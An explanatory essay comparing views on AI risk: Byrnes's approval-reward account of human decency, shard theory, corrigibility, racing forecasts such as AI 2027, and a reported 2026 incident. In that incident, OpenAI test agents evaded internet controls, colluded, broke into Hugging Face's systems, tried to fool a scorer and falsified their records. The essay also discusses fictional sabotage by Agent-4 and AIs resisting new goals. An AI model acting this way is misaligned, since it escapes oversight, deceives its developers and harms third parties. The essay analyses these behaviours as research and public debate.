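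Suppose a plant manager is alone in the factory on a Sunday, wondering whether to run a machine without its guard. If she has learned only from fines, the empty building is an opportunity to run it unguarded. If she pictures a foreman she admires, she may put the guard on. Ruth's father met managers of the first kind, so approval reward evidently doesn't guarantee good conduct. It can even cause bad conduct if the people a manager admires think using a guard is cowardly.

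Approval reward also affects what people want to want. For an agent without it, the main effect of wanting something is getting it, so such an agent that wants X will also approve of wanting X. But people often disapprove of their desires. They want sweets and wish they didn't, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes thinks the desires people endorse are mostly those that would impress their friends and idols.

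### Would future AI have it?

Byrnes believes that optimists and pessimists about alignment often make opposite predictions about whether an AI's motives would resemble human ones, without noticing that they do. Intuitions about decent people are a fair guide to future AI if it has something like approval reward, but they mislead us if it doesn't. He distinguishes three cases.

Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, and the people who wrote it had approval reward. Unsurprisingly, the models show some of the same behaviour, and many people find this hopeful. Pessimists reply that the behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't think language models will lead to AI as generally capable as people. He thinks imitating humans makes them safer but also stops them from getting far beyond what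 humans already know.

Byrnes expects reinforcement-learning agents to have no approval reward unless programmers put it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to do that, since nearly all published reward functions are behaviorist and neuroscientists haven't worked out the human version. Even an exact copy might not work in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Competitors might also leave it out. Byrnes counts LeCun among those who expect advanced AI to be of roughly this kind. If so, LeCun's reassurance about evolution also gives reason for worry, because a machine that never evolved would lack both an instinct for domination and the instinct that makes people care what others think of them.

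**Utility maximizers** are idealized agents that rank possible futures and choose whatever leads to the best one. Byrnes can't see how to fit approval reward into this framework so that it would have the effects it has in humans. If he is right, theorists who reason about such agents will naturally find human decency hard to explain, and other people will find the agents bizarre.

Two people could accept everything Byrnes says about human beings and still disagree completely about AI, because one expects language models to keep improving and the other expects something new to replace them. Their disagreement would be about technology, and their shared model of human behaviour would explain only why that technology matters.

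### What people take for granted

Byrnes traces several common intuitions to approval reward, including the intuition that it is normal and often good for your goals to change. Most people expect to care about somewhat different things in twenty years and don't try to prevent it. An AI that wants to cure cancer and lacks approval reward would want to keep that goal until it had found a cure, because otherwise the work might stop. So it would resist being given new goals, which is the correction LeCun was counting on.

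Another disagreement concerns *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks normal people would say that if you are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike how you're doing it, you should try something else. Byrnes agrees that they would, but he thinks it's because they care whether others approve. An AI that only wanted the creatures to be healthy might treat their objections as one more obstacle.

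People are also suspicious of someone who follows a plan purely for its distant results. An 18-year-old might start a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in fifteen years. She has never been a doctor, so no past reward can have trained her to want it. Byrnes thinks she is usually motivated today by pride, or by the thought of what others will think of her. Someone saving for a car likewise enjoys telling friends about the plan, or imagines telling them. When a person takes a well-paid job to give the money to charity, many people assume she really wants the status. They find it hard to believe that anyone would carry out a plan that others frown on for its results alone. Byrnes expects AIs without approval reward to carry out such plans all the time.

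Byrnes's last example is the stability of institutions. People trust a burglar alarm even though its installer could be a thief, and they trust the police even though the police have weapons. Byrnes thinks it is hopelessly difficult to design rules that would hold up if everyone were a potential traitor, and that no society has managed it. He thinks institutions work because something like 99% of people take pride in following norms and will go to some trouble to punish those who don't. As evidence, he notes that a good constitution isn't enough to make a corrupt country as well governed as Switzerland.

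Law enforcement can depend heavily on the share of officials who are honest. Suppose that catching a fraud requires five officials in a row to act honestly. If 99% of officials are honest and they act independently, the fraud is caught 95% of the time. If half are honest, it is caught only 3% of the time. Byrnes expects none of the future AIs he has in mind to be intrinsically motivated to follow norms. If he is right, LeCun's appeal to thousands of years of law is much weaker, because the people who enforced those laws mostly wanted to enforce them.

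### Is human kindness a strategy?

One critic rejects Byrnes's question, arguing that people *are* ruthless power-seekers and that we fail to notice because we have a naive idea of what successful power-seeking looks like. Someone who wants influence usually does better by making allies and keeping promises than by robbing people. Another reader suggests that a sufficiently intelligent AI might learn unaided to ask what the community would approve of, because doing so is a good rule in an unpredictable world. For example, the waiter you tip today could save you from a mugger tomorrow.

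Byrnes agrees that a selfish agent would often behave this way, but argues that a clever agent that understands why a rule works will also see when it stops working. He used to always wear boots in the snow, but now that he understands the reason for the rule, he sometimes doesn't. An AI that cooperated because it needed people would have no reason to continue once it no longer needed them. The critics' account of human beings may therefore be less reassuring than Byrnes's. If people are decent only because others could punish or abandon them, we should worry more about a machine that nobody can punish.

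He also has some evidence that the human drive is innate. Concern for approval appears early in life, varies from person to person, and persists when people know that nothing else depends on the approval. About 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, which he attributes mainly to weak approval reward and weak sympathy, a related drive. These observations fit his theory, but they could also be explained by a habit that people learn early and keep after it stops being useful.

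Another complaint is that approval reward is too flexible a concept. If it explains both saving for a car and spending money to impress people, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it. The problem is worst when Byrnes says that a person with no audience must be imagining one. Sociopaths should provide a test, because his account implies that they will be bad at plans whose early steps bring no pleasure except pride. Many of them are impulsive, but Byrnes attributes this to chronically low arousal, so he can't also count it as support. Some of his claims could be proved wrong. For example, he predicts that sociopaths will care little about prestige for its own sake but may still crave dominance, which he thinks comes from a separate drive. The best test would be to find the hypothesized cells and see whether their activity predicts who follows a norm in private.

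Some readers object that Byrnes has the burden of proof backwards. Humans are the only example we have of general intelligence, and nearly all of them are social, so these readers ask why he treats ruthlessness as the natural state of a mind and decency as the thing to explain. One of them adds that an AI able to deceive whole societies would need a deep understanding of people, and that in humans such understanding comes with empathy.

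Byrnes replies that a mind can easily understand others without feeling compassion for them. Torturers know that their victims have feelings, and we lock prison doors because we know that prisoners want to escape. He then describes two ways a machine could do something as difficult as running a company for years. It could imitate people, as language models do, or it could have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. He thinks the second method is ruthless unless someone adds a restraint. His historical examples show that understanding without compassion is possible, but not how often actual training would produce minds like that, which is what Turner wanted the 2019 debaters to discuss.

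Even an AI with approval reward might not care about human approval. A reader points out that birds have preferences, but people don't consult them when deciding what to eat. People also discount the opinions of strangers and enemies. An AI could care as much as any human about what its peers think, but count only other AIs as peers.

### Shard theory, and whether safe motives must be human

Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope explain human values differently. In their *shard theory*, reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before it, making them more likely in similar situations. A toddler who drinks some juice and likes it becomes more inclined to reach for juice when she sees it, and later to plan how to get some. Each of these learned influences is a *shard*. She develops many shards, concerning things such as friends, honesty and food, and her actions result from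 competition and compromise among them. She comes to value the things themselves, not the reward signal that shaped those values.

According to shard theory, reinforcement doesn't usually produce single-minded maximizers, so no special ingredient is needed to explain why people aren't single-minded. An AI might acquire real concern for people in a similar way, if its training rewarded it when it was already thinking about their welfare. Shard theory is compatible with humans having innate social rewards, but if it is right, the exact form of those rewards matters less than Byrnes thinks.

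The two theories lead to different predictions about the robot with the secret button. A shard theorist can say that if the robot was thinking about the rule when the reward came, it may come to care about the rule. Byrnes thinks it would not, or would quickly unlearn this if it did, because cheating unseen brings no penalty and sometimes brings reward. The answer could depend on how often the robot gets to cheat during training. If it never has the chance, nothing corrects its attachment to the rule, but if it often does, Byrnes's prediction looks more likely.

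All these arguments seem to assume that an AI would be safe if its motives were like ours. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safe motives can be quite alien, as long as the AI follows instructions safely in the situations that matter. For example, an AI that obeyed out of an odd fondness for well-formed instructions would have no human motive, but it might still hand back control when told to. This is hard to check because the situations that matter most are those in which the AI really could seize power, and nobody can safely stage one as a test.

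Human motives don't guarantee safety either. One of Byrnes's readers says he wouldn't trust even himself with a pill that made him superintelligent and immortal, and Byrnes agrees that people with power are frightening. So someone could become more worried after being convinced that AI will resemble us. Whether an AI's motives would be human is a crux only for those who also think that people behave well when nobody can stop them.

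### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity problems when many of them got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about this at the time. The case is therefore a rare example of how such systems act when nobody is stopping them, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the models had reduced safeguards.

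OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study about 1,300 records of what the agents did. The records included the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

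Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they set out to learn how it worked and how to fool it, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face. METR had AI tools classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent.

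| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting a target program reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Someone persuaded by Russell's coffee robot argument will see this as an example of it. Nobody gave the agents a wish to break into companies or collect credentials. Doing so became attractive because it seemed to help with a test score. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most joined anyway.

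LeCun and Zador's side can reply that the table shows no agent that wanted to rule anyone. They can say that the agents wanted to pass a badly designed test, with some of the usual protections switched off, and that designers can fix both problems. This is a fair reading of what the agents wanted. But OpenAI's staff are not stupid, so these design failures are harder to reconcile with LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would give a powerful system a bad objective without adequate safeguards.

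The agents' treatment of each other doesn't fit either side's account as neatly. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that the others could learn something. One was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it seems to have agreed, partly for the sake of fairness. Agents apologized to the group after raising false alarms. A simple instinct for self-preservation would not produce this behaviour. Instrumental reasoning could explain some of it, because several of these agents thought they could no longer succeed at their own tasks. But an agent that cared only about its own score would then have had no reason to help the others.

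The agents' behaviour looks a lot like approval reward, which Byrnes would expect from a model that imitates people. But the approval that mattered seems to have come from other agents. If so, the incident resembles the case of the birds, with Hugging Face's staff as the birds. A more ordinary explanation is that the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since a researcher told METR that their training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases. At least one agent refused to take part. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes its reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious, and asks for the agent's name so that people can honour it.

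Ruth would point to the tampering. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications, which mostly look like tests of the method. This closely resembles putting the guards back on inspection day. Owen could answer that, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person, and openly described this in their chains of thought. METR suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought, since OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, their openness is weak evidence of honesty.

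OpenAI's explanation emphasizes training. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, as a common problem, and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment. OpenAI found that its models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses as training went on, and that a model which succeeded after using an unauthorized message board was more likely to use one again. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour first appeared in May and that OpenAI considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. On this account, the agents may have sought access because doing so had been rewarded before, rather than because they had worked out that their goal required it.

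Some readers think this makes the incident sound too ordinary. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* accuses the company of treating the problem as mostly prosaic, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. But an ordinary cause can still be alarming. If rewarding success reliably teaches systems to seek access they shouldn't have, instrumental convergence doesn't require an idealized agent that calculates its best plan.

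The evidence about motives has serious limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools to read most of the records. They did not check the classifications in the table closely, and they warn that the tools tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they described, which may make the agents seem better than they were. The study covered only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so it can't show how common these motives were among the rest. A chain of thought also may not reveal everything that influenced an action.

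### What would separate the views?

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Controlled versions of the incident could help answer both questions.

Testers could give an agent an impossible task in a sealed simulation of a company's network and leave someone else's credentials within reach. The credentials could plainly help with the task in some runs and plainly couldn't in others. If the agent takes them only when they could help, it is treating access as a means, as Russell's argument predicts. If it takes them regardless, training has probably given it a habit, or else it wants access for its own sake. Retraining without the rewards for such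 tricks should weaken a habit, but an agent that works out the advantage afresh each time would soon start taking credentials again.

To look for approval reward, the testers could add a note from the owner of the credentials, saying she would be upset if anyone used them but has no way of finding out. An agent that cares what people think should hold back, while the note would make no difference to one that cares only about its score. The testers should then repeat the experiment with a note from another AI agent. If the agent holds back after reading the AI's note but not the human's, it has something like approval reward, but directed at the wrong audience.

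Ruth would want to be sure the agent believed the owner was real, for the same reason she distrusted the safety tests. Owen should remember that a hundred copies of one model may all behave alike, so a hundred runs could provide little more evidence than one. Even a clear result would apply only to the models of the time. Byrnes's prediction is about systems that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people. The most direct test would therefore start with one language model and give successive copies more and more reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. If the copies respect the owner's wishes less as they become more capable, Byrnes has good reason for his pessimism about such systems. If their respect for her wishes doesn't decline, human decency may last longer in such systems than he expects.

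## Will people and institutions respond in time?

LeCun responded to the coffee robot example by saying that people would notice a bad objective and correct it before it did much harm. That depends on how managers, customers and governments behave, and two forecasts published about two weeks apart in April 2025 rest partly on opposite assumptions about their behaviour.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and with people in control. In *AI 2027* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors tell a month-by-month story about a company that automates its own research. In the ending they found most plausible, the company comes to depend on an AI that is secretly working against it. They weren't confident about the date. They thought 2027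 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later.

### Why people might have decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages between a new method and its effects. *Invention* produces the method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns it into products. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society, which may require new laws or new ways of organizing work. Better models speed up the first stage, but the later stages depend mostly on people. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that the pace of adoption depends on how fast human behaviour can change.

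One of their examples is the electrification of factories. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them, none of which they could have learned from a better dynamo.

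Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to be just as slow to change their habits now. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

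Narayanan and Kapoor also expect managers and regulators to be cautious when mistakes have serious consequences. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because nobody could be sure how a more complex model would fail.

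They have a lower opinion of competing companies, which they grant have often raced to cut corners on safety, for instance in meatpacking, mining and steamboats. They say this happens when a company can leave others to pay for its accidents, and stops when regulation makes the company pay.

They think most of the risk comes from using AI rather than developing it, so if use spreads slowly, mistakes will appear while the systems making them still control little. They therefore expect, given these assumptions, that careless companies will lose customers or licences and that regulators will deal with what the market misses. On this view, nobody has to foresee a particular accident, as long as people can learn from it before a worse one happens.

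### Why they might have weeks

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, avoids the slow stages by concentrating on AI that speeds up its own AI research. It keeps its second major model, Agent-2, inside the company. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 make a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. This can happen without any change in offices or hospitals. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree that some institutions adopt AI slowly. In their scenario, bureaucracy delays the Defense Department's use of OpenBrain's models.

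The managers don't consider themselves reckless. They have a safety team and say they take its concerns seriously, but they expect people who are worried to prove their case. The team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work, but the evidence is circumstantial. The Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind, and the managers fear that a pause would give China control of the future.

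Other people in the story also respond to competition. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry, who warn him against nationalizing OpenBrain. Officials discuss an arms-control treaty but prefer to increase America's lead. Smaller American companies call for regulation once they realize they can't keep up, and China's leaders want a treaty because they are behind. When China later offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning. The parties never agree to a slowdown because only those who are behind want one.

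### When does it pay a company to wait?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) presents careful development as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that they all take care, but one that does so alone may lose business to the others. Companies also have ordinary reasons to be careful, including lawsuits and regulation, though these seem weaker for AI than in most industries.

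A simple inequality shows where the two forecasts differ. Suppose that delaying a product would lower the probability of an accident by d. The accident would do harm worth H, of which the company would have to pay a share s. By waiting, it would lose L to its competitors. It gains from waiting only if

s × d × H > L.

Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion and delaying a product's release would lower its probability by 5 percentage points. The delay then prevents an average of $5 billion in damage. A company that pays a fifth of the damage saves $1 billion on average by waiting. If L, the amount it loses by waiting, is $2 billion, it releases the product now. If a new law makes it pay three-fifths of the damage, waiting saves it $3 billion, so it waits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to end a race in this way.

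Now suppose that being first is worth $10 billion. Even a company that had to pay for all the damage would save only $5 billion by waiting, so it would still go ahead. Most of that $10 billion would otherwise have gone to a competitor, so society might lose very little from the delay. Liability isn't enough here, but a rule that makes every company wait could work, because no company would fall behind its competitors by waiting.

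OpenBrain's managers think L is enormous, because they believe the winner of the race will control the future. Courts also can't collect more than a company owns. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a careless company's bankruptcy would be little comfort if the company had first brought down civilization. They see this as a reason to prevent any company from becoming that powerful.

Countries have no common regulator to make them all wait. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) examines how the risks states take depend on who is ahead and how much performance they must give up for safety. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described an essay proposing a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Such an agreement would reduce L for both countries, provided each could check that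 the other was keeping to it.

### People or technology?

L depends partly on how fast the technology improves. If OpenBrain's research went at an ordinary pace, it would lose two months of progress by pausing for two months. When it makes a year's progress every week, the same pause means forgoing more than eight years' worth. The same manager could therefore agree to pause in the first case and refuse in the second.

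Assumptions about people matter most to someone who already expects very fast progress. If OpenBrain's managers worked in the world that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would probably cut corners and cause accidents, but governments would have decades to respond. If the officials in *AI 2027* demanded strong evidence of safety before they let anyone use a new model, Agent-4 might never get the chance to build its successor. *AI 2027* includes a second ending along these lines, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

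Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that so much depends on speed. In their guide, they expect outside obstacles to limit AI's power even if AI could improve its own design, because a better design doesn't remove the need for experiments, permits or cooperative customers. But they acknowledge in a footnote that such self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

Some critics think they rely too heavily on history. *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. That seems right, since Kokotajlo and his co-authors also describe a slow start.

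### The lesson of self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as a modern case in which the safer company did better. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo and had a worse safety record, and California revoked its licence to operate without a safety driver. Marcus adds in *I lost my license* that Cruise seemed to have damaged trust in the company by being slow to acknowledge what had happened with one of its cars. Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and introduced its cars cautiously. According to *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), anyone with a smartphone can now hail a Waymo in parts of six American cities.

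Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Waymo succeeded partly because of its safety. This is plausible, since Cruise lost its licence, but they compare only four companies, and one of them, Tesla, has been aggressive and has not yet clearly suffered for it.

The case also had features that an accident at an AI laboratory might lack. Self-driving cars crash on public streets, where witnesses can see whose car it was. This fits Owen's model, in which companies fear blame more than they dislike causing harm. An AI may misbehave unseen inside a data centre, and the company may be the only one able to report it. California could also ground Cruise without fearing that a hostile country would gain an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a domain where things turned out differently.

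### Would a visible accident make people act?

A *warning shot* is a failure serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Someone who expects people to act on warning shots can think companies are careless and still be fairly calm about AI.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks we will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. There are precedents. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which automatically stop trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention nuclear power, whose accidents harmed people nearby and provoked such a strong backlash that in many countries the industry never recovered. In that case, the public may even have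 overreacted.

People respond to a warning in *AI 2027* too. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* the safety team's memo about Agent-4. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee, but several of its members run OpenBrain, and it votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain then makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear but the problem remains.

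The oversight committee in AI 2027 could fail even if none of its members were stupid or corrupt. The instruments that detect deceptive thoughts in Agent-4 also give false alarms, so the members can't tell whether a warning is real. The losses from stopping seem much more certain. And the fixes remove the evidence of a problem, so they appear to have worked.

A warning can also make people race harder. When Chinese spies steal Agent-2 earlier in the story, American officials conclude that they must protect their lead. If people learn both that their AI is dangerous and that a rival is close behind, they have reasons to slow down and to speed up.

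The time left after the warning matters as well. Only a month passes between the leaked memo and OpenBrain's use of Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 has designed to serve its own ends. No legislature is likely to write and enforce a law in that time. Regulation of steamboats and mines did eventually work, but only after many people had died. Terrible as it was, learning from accidents was possible because no single accident was big enough to prevent it.

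### Adoption since the forecasts

The figures on adoption by American firms fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well. The share of firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, it would pass half in a little under five years. That would be quick compared with electricity, but the series measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor stress.

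Kokotajlo and his co-authors can accept these numbers, because OpenBrain doesn't need the typical firm to use its models. Adoption inside AI companies matters much more to their forecast. In June 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

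This is much closer to OpenBrain than to the electric factory, but the figure is Anthropic's own, and writing code is only part of research. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and expected its role to grow gradually. If AI companies automate most of their work but their research hardly speeds up, Kokotajlo and his co-authors will have been wrong about what drives their story. If it speeds up greatly, the slow growth in the Census series will be much less reassuring.

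### A broken promise and two pauses

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

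OpenBrain's managers reason the same way about DeepCent, so this event supports the racing model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on voluntary promises, and they would expect a company to cut back on safety if nobody held it responsible for accidents. But they think market forces will often give companies enough reason to be careful. Anthropic evidently judged that waiting might hurt it in the market.

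OpenAI's behaviour that summer is harder to explain with the racing model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until August 28, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. On September 20 an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by September 25 it had announced a much broader pause in the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

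The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the broader pause to the chatbot incident. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Either way, a leading company stopped valuable work after visible failures, although it had close competitors and no government had ordered it to stop. According to a Reuters summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

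Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the pauses, since a model that doesn't stay within its limits is a bad product. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could point to their slowdown ending, but they thought the race ending was more plausible, so the pauses should count somewhat against their view of managers. How much they count depends on what OpenAI does next. The August pause was short, and new trouble began within a month after it ended, which looks a lot like the quick fixes in their story.

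The incidents also cause a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. These agents were still in testing or training when they got out, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks can't protect anyone from a model that its developer hasn't released. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent tools and a route to the internet is already a form of deployment, and that ordinary security should have contained the agent. But they wrote in their guide that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard, and two escapes in three months from one of the world's leading AI companies make that less plausible.

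Ruth and Owen had agreed to record what a developer does when its model reaches a limit the developer has published, and they now have a case. On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Owen can say that the company held back the dangerous part, while Ruth can point out that it released the model almost as soon as it announced the danger. Their definition of holding back required new protections that brought the results under the limit, but they never settled whether to test the model itself or the restricted version that customers receive.

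### Calls to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. A few days later, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

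Amodei's proposal involves a collective action problem. A company can let evaluators in without losing much ground, so it can do that alone, but it could fall far behind if it slowed down alone. In *AI 2027*, companies ask for restraint when they are behind. Two of the leading companies have now called for it, which the story didn't predict, but neither had agreed to a common pace by early October. The racing model will have failed an important test if the companies slow down together and outsiders can confirm it, and passed if they go on endorsing restraint while each waits for the others.

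On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies joined voluntarily, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it morally binding and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

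Both sides can find what they expected in the accord. It came about eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which is quick for a government, and auditing is one of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they attribute aviation's safety mainly to regulators' power to penalize companies, and the accord creates no such power. It is more like OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, which reassured people without changing what the company did.

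We will learn more when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model whose developer has a competitor a few months behind. If the company delays the release until it has fixed the fault, and the auditor can confirm the fix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors have underestimated such audits. If the company releases the model anyway and loses neither customers nor its freedom to operate, Narayanan and Kapoor have overestimated them. We would learn little about either forecast from a company that lets its auditor see only harmless models, so the auditor should publish which models it examined and which tests it was allowed to run.

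## What did forecasters and AI experts find when they searched for their cruxes?

Ruth and Owen chose an event to watch, agreed on what would count, and worked out beforehand how the result should change their minds. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to do much the same. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Their article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

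The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate near-term forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

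Some readers blamed the tournament for the two sides' failure to move closer. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't have absorbed them in a couple of months while debating a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If they were right, a longer conversation with better-informed people should have brought the two sides closer.

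### Eight weeks of conversation

The 2023 project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence should change their minds. The skeptical group had eleven members, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had eleven members, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

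They were forecasting how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent and tried to summarize that person's view. The skeptics also read background material on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

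| Credence in existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' credences hardly changed, with the mean falling and the median rising. Six concerned participants lowered their credence and none raised it, but little of this change came from the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said they had become more hopeful about how governments and the public would respond to AI. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another of the six had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

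Those three people changed what they expected of society and came to think catastrophe less likely. This is direct evidence that assumptions about institutions affect some people's views of AI. Yet when the institute asked the concerned group how particular policies would affect their forecasts, they often expected little change. People may therefore be poor judges of their own cruxes, even after weeks of looking for them.

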